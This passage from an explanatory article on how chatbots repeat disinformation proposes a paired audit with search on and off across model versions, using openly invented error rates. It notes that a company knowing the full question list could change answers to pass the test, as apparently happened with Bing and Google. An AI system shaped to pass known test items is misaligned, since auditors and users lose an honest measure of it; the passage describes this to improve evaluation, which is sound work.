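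Mistral told NewsGuard that it filters disinformation sources out of its training data and blacklists untrustworthy sites in search. Its chatbot still repeated 38 per cent of the pro-China claims across the two languages in July 2026, one of the worst results. The blacklist evidently did not cover Xinhua, which the chatbot cited for the Taiwanese petition.

### An audit that would separate search from training

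Ordinary chatbots are poorly suited to testing whether a falsehood was retrieved from the web or learned in training, because the tester doesn't control the search. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search, as most users would (*Additional methodological details appendix*, 2025). This is a sensible way to measure what users see, but a false answer could have come from either source. They also made brief, unsystematic comparisons of Grok-2 with Grok-3 and of ChatGPT-4o with its smaller version (*Model comparison appendix*, 2025). Full Fact asked the same questions before and after publishing its fact checks, which is a better way to follow a claim over time, but it too tested chatbots as people normally use them.

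A paired audit would ask the same model the same questions with search on and with search off, then do both again with the next version. Developers who sell access to dated versions often let programmers turn search on and off. Suppose the questions concern falsehoods that fact-checkers had debunked before either version's training cutoff, and the two versions repeat them at these invented rates:

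| | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Older version | 40% | 25% |
| Newer version | 25% | 20% |

With search off, the error rate falls by 15 points from one version to the next, so the newer version's weights encode fewer of the falsehoods. Search lowers the error rate by 15 points in the older version but only 5 in the newer one. An audit of the public chatbot would measure only the rates with search on, in the right-hand column, and would report an improvement of just 5 points.

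The audit should test both versions on the same day, so that they search the same web. The testers could also save the pages one version fetched and give them to the other. If the newer version did better with identical pages, the improvement would be due to evaluating them more critically rather than searching more skilfully.

Pairing also shows when search does harm. Suppose that in 200 questions on 200 separate claims, search corrects 30 false answers and turns 10 correct answers false. The overall error rate falls by 10 points, and a split as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand times. But an average would hide the 10 spoiled answers, which a search company most needs to see.

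The questions should include some claims that appeared after both cutoffs and others that the testers made up and never published. If a model with search off agrees with an invented claim, such as that Eldmere's town hall burned down in 1911, it is going along with the question rather than repeating a falsehood learned in training. NPR and NewsGuard both use questions that assume a falsehood is true, and some of the errors they count may be of this kind. The rate of agreement with made-up claims provides a baseline for the rates on real ones. The list should also include true statements, because otherwise a model that denied everything would get a perfect score.

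Turning search off can change other things, such as the instructions a company gives the model or the model's willingness to answer, so the testers should count refusals separately. They would also have to run the old version before its developer retires it. They should keep part of the question list private, because a company that has the whole list can change or remove its answers to those questions without changing the rest of its system. The Bing summaries that vanished after NPR's test suggest this, and Google told NPR that it had already updated some of its own answers.
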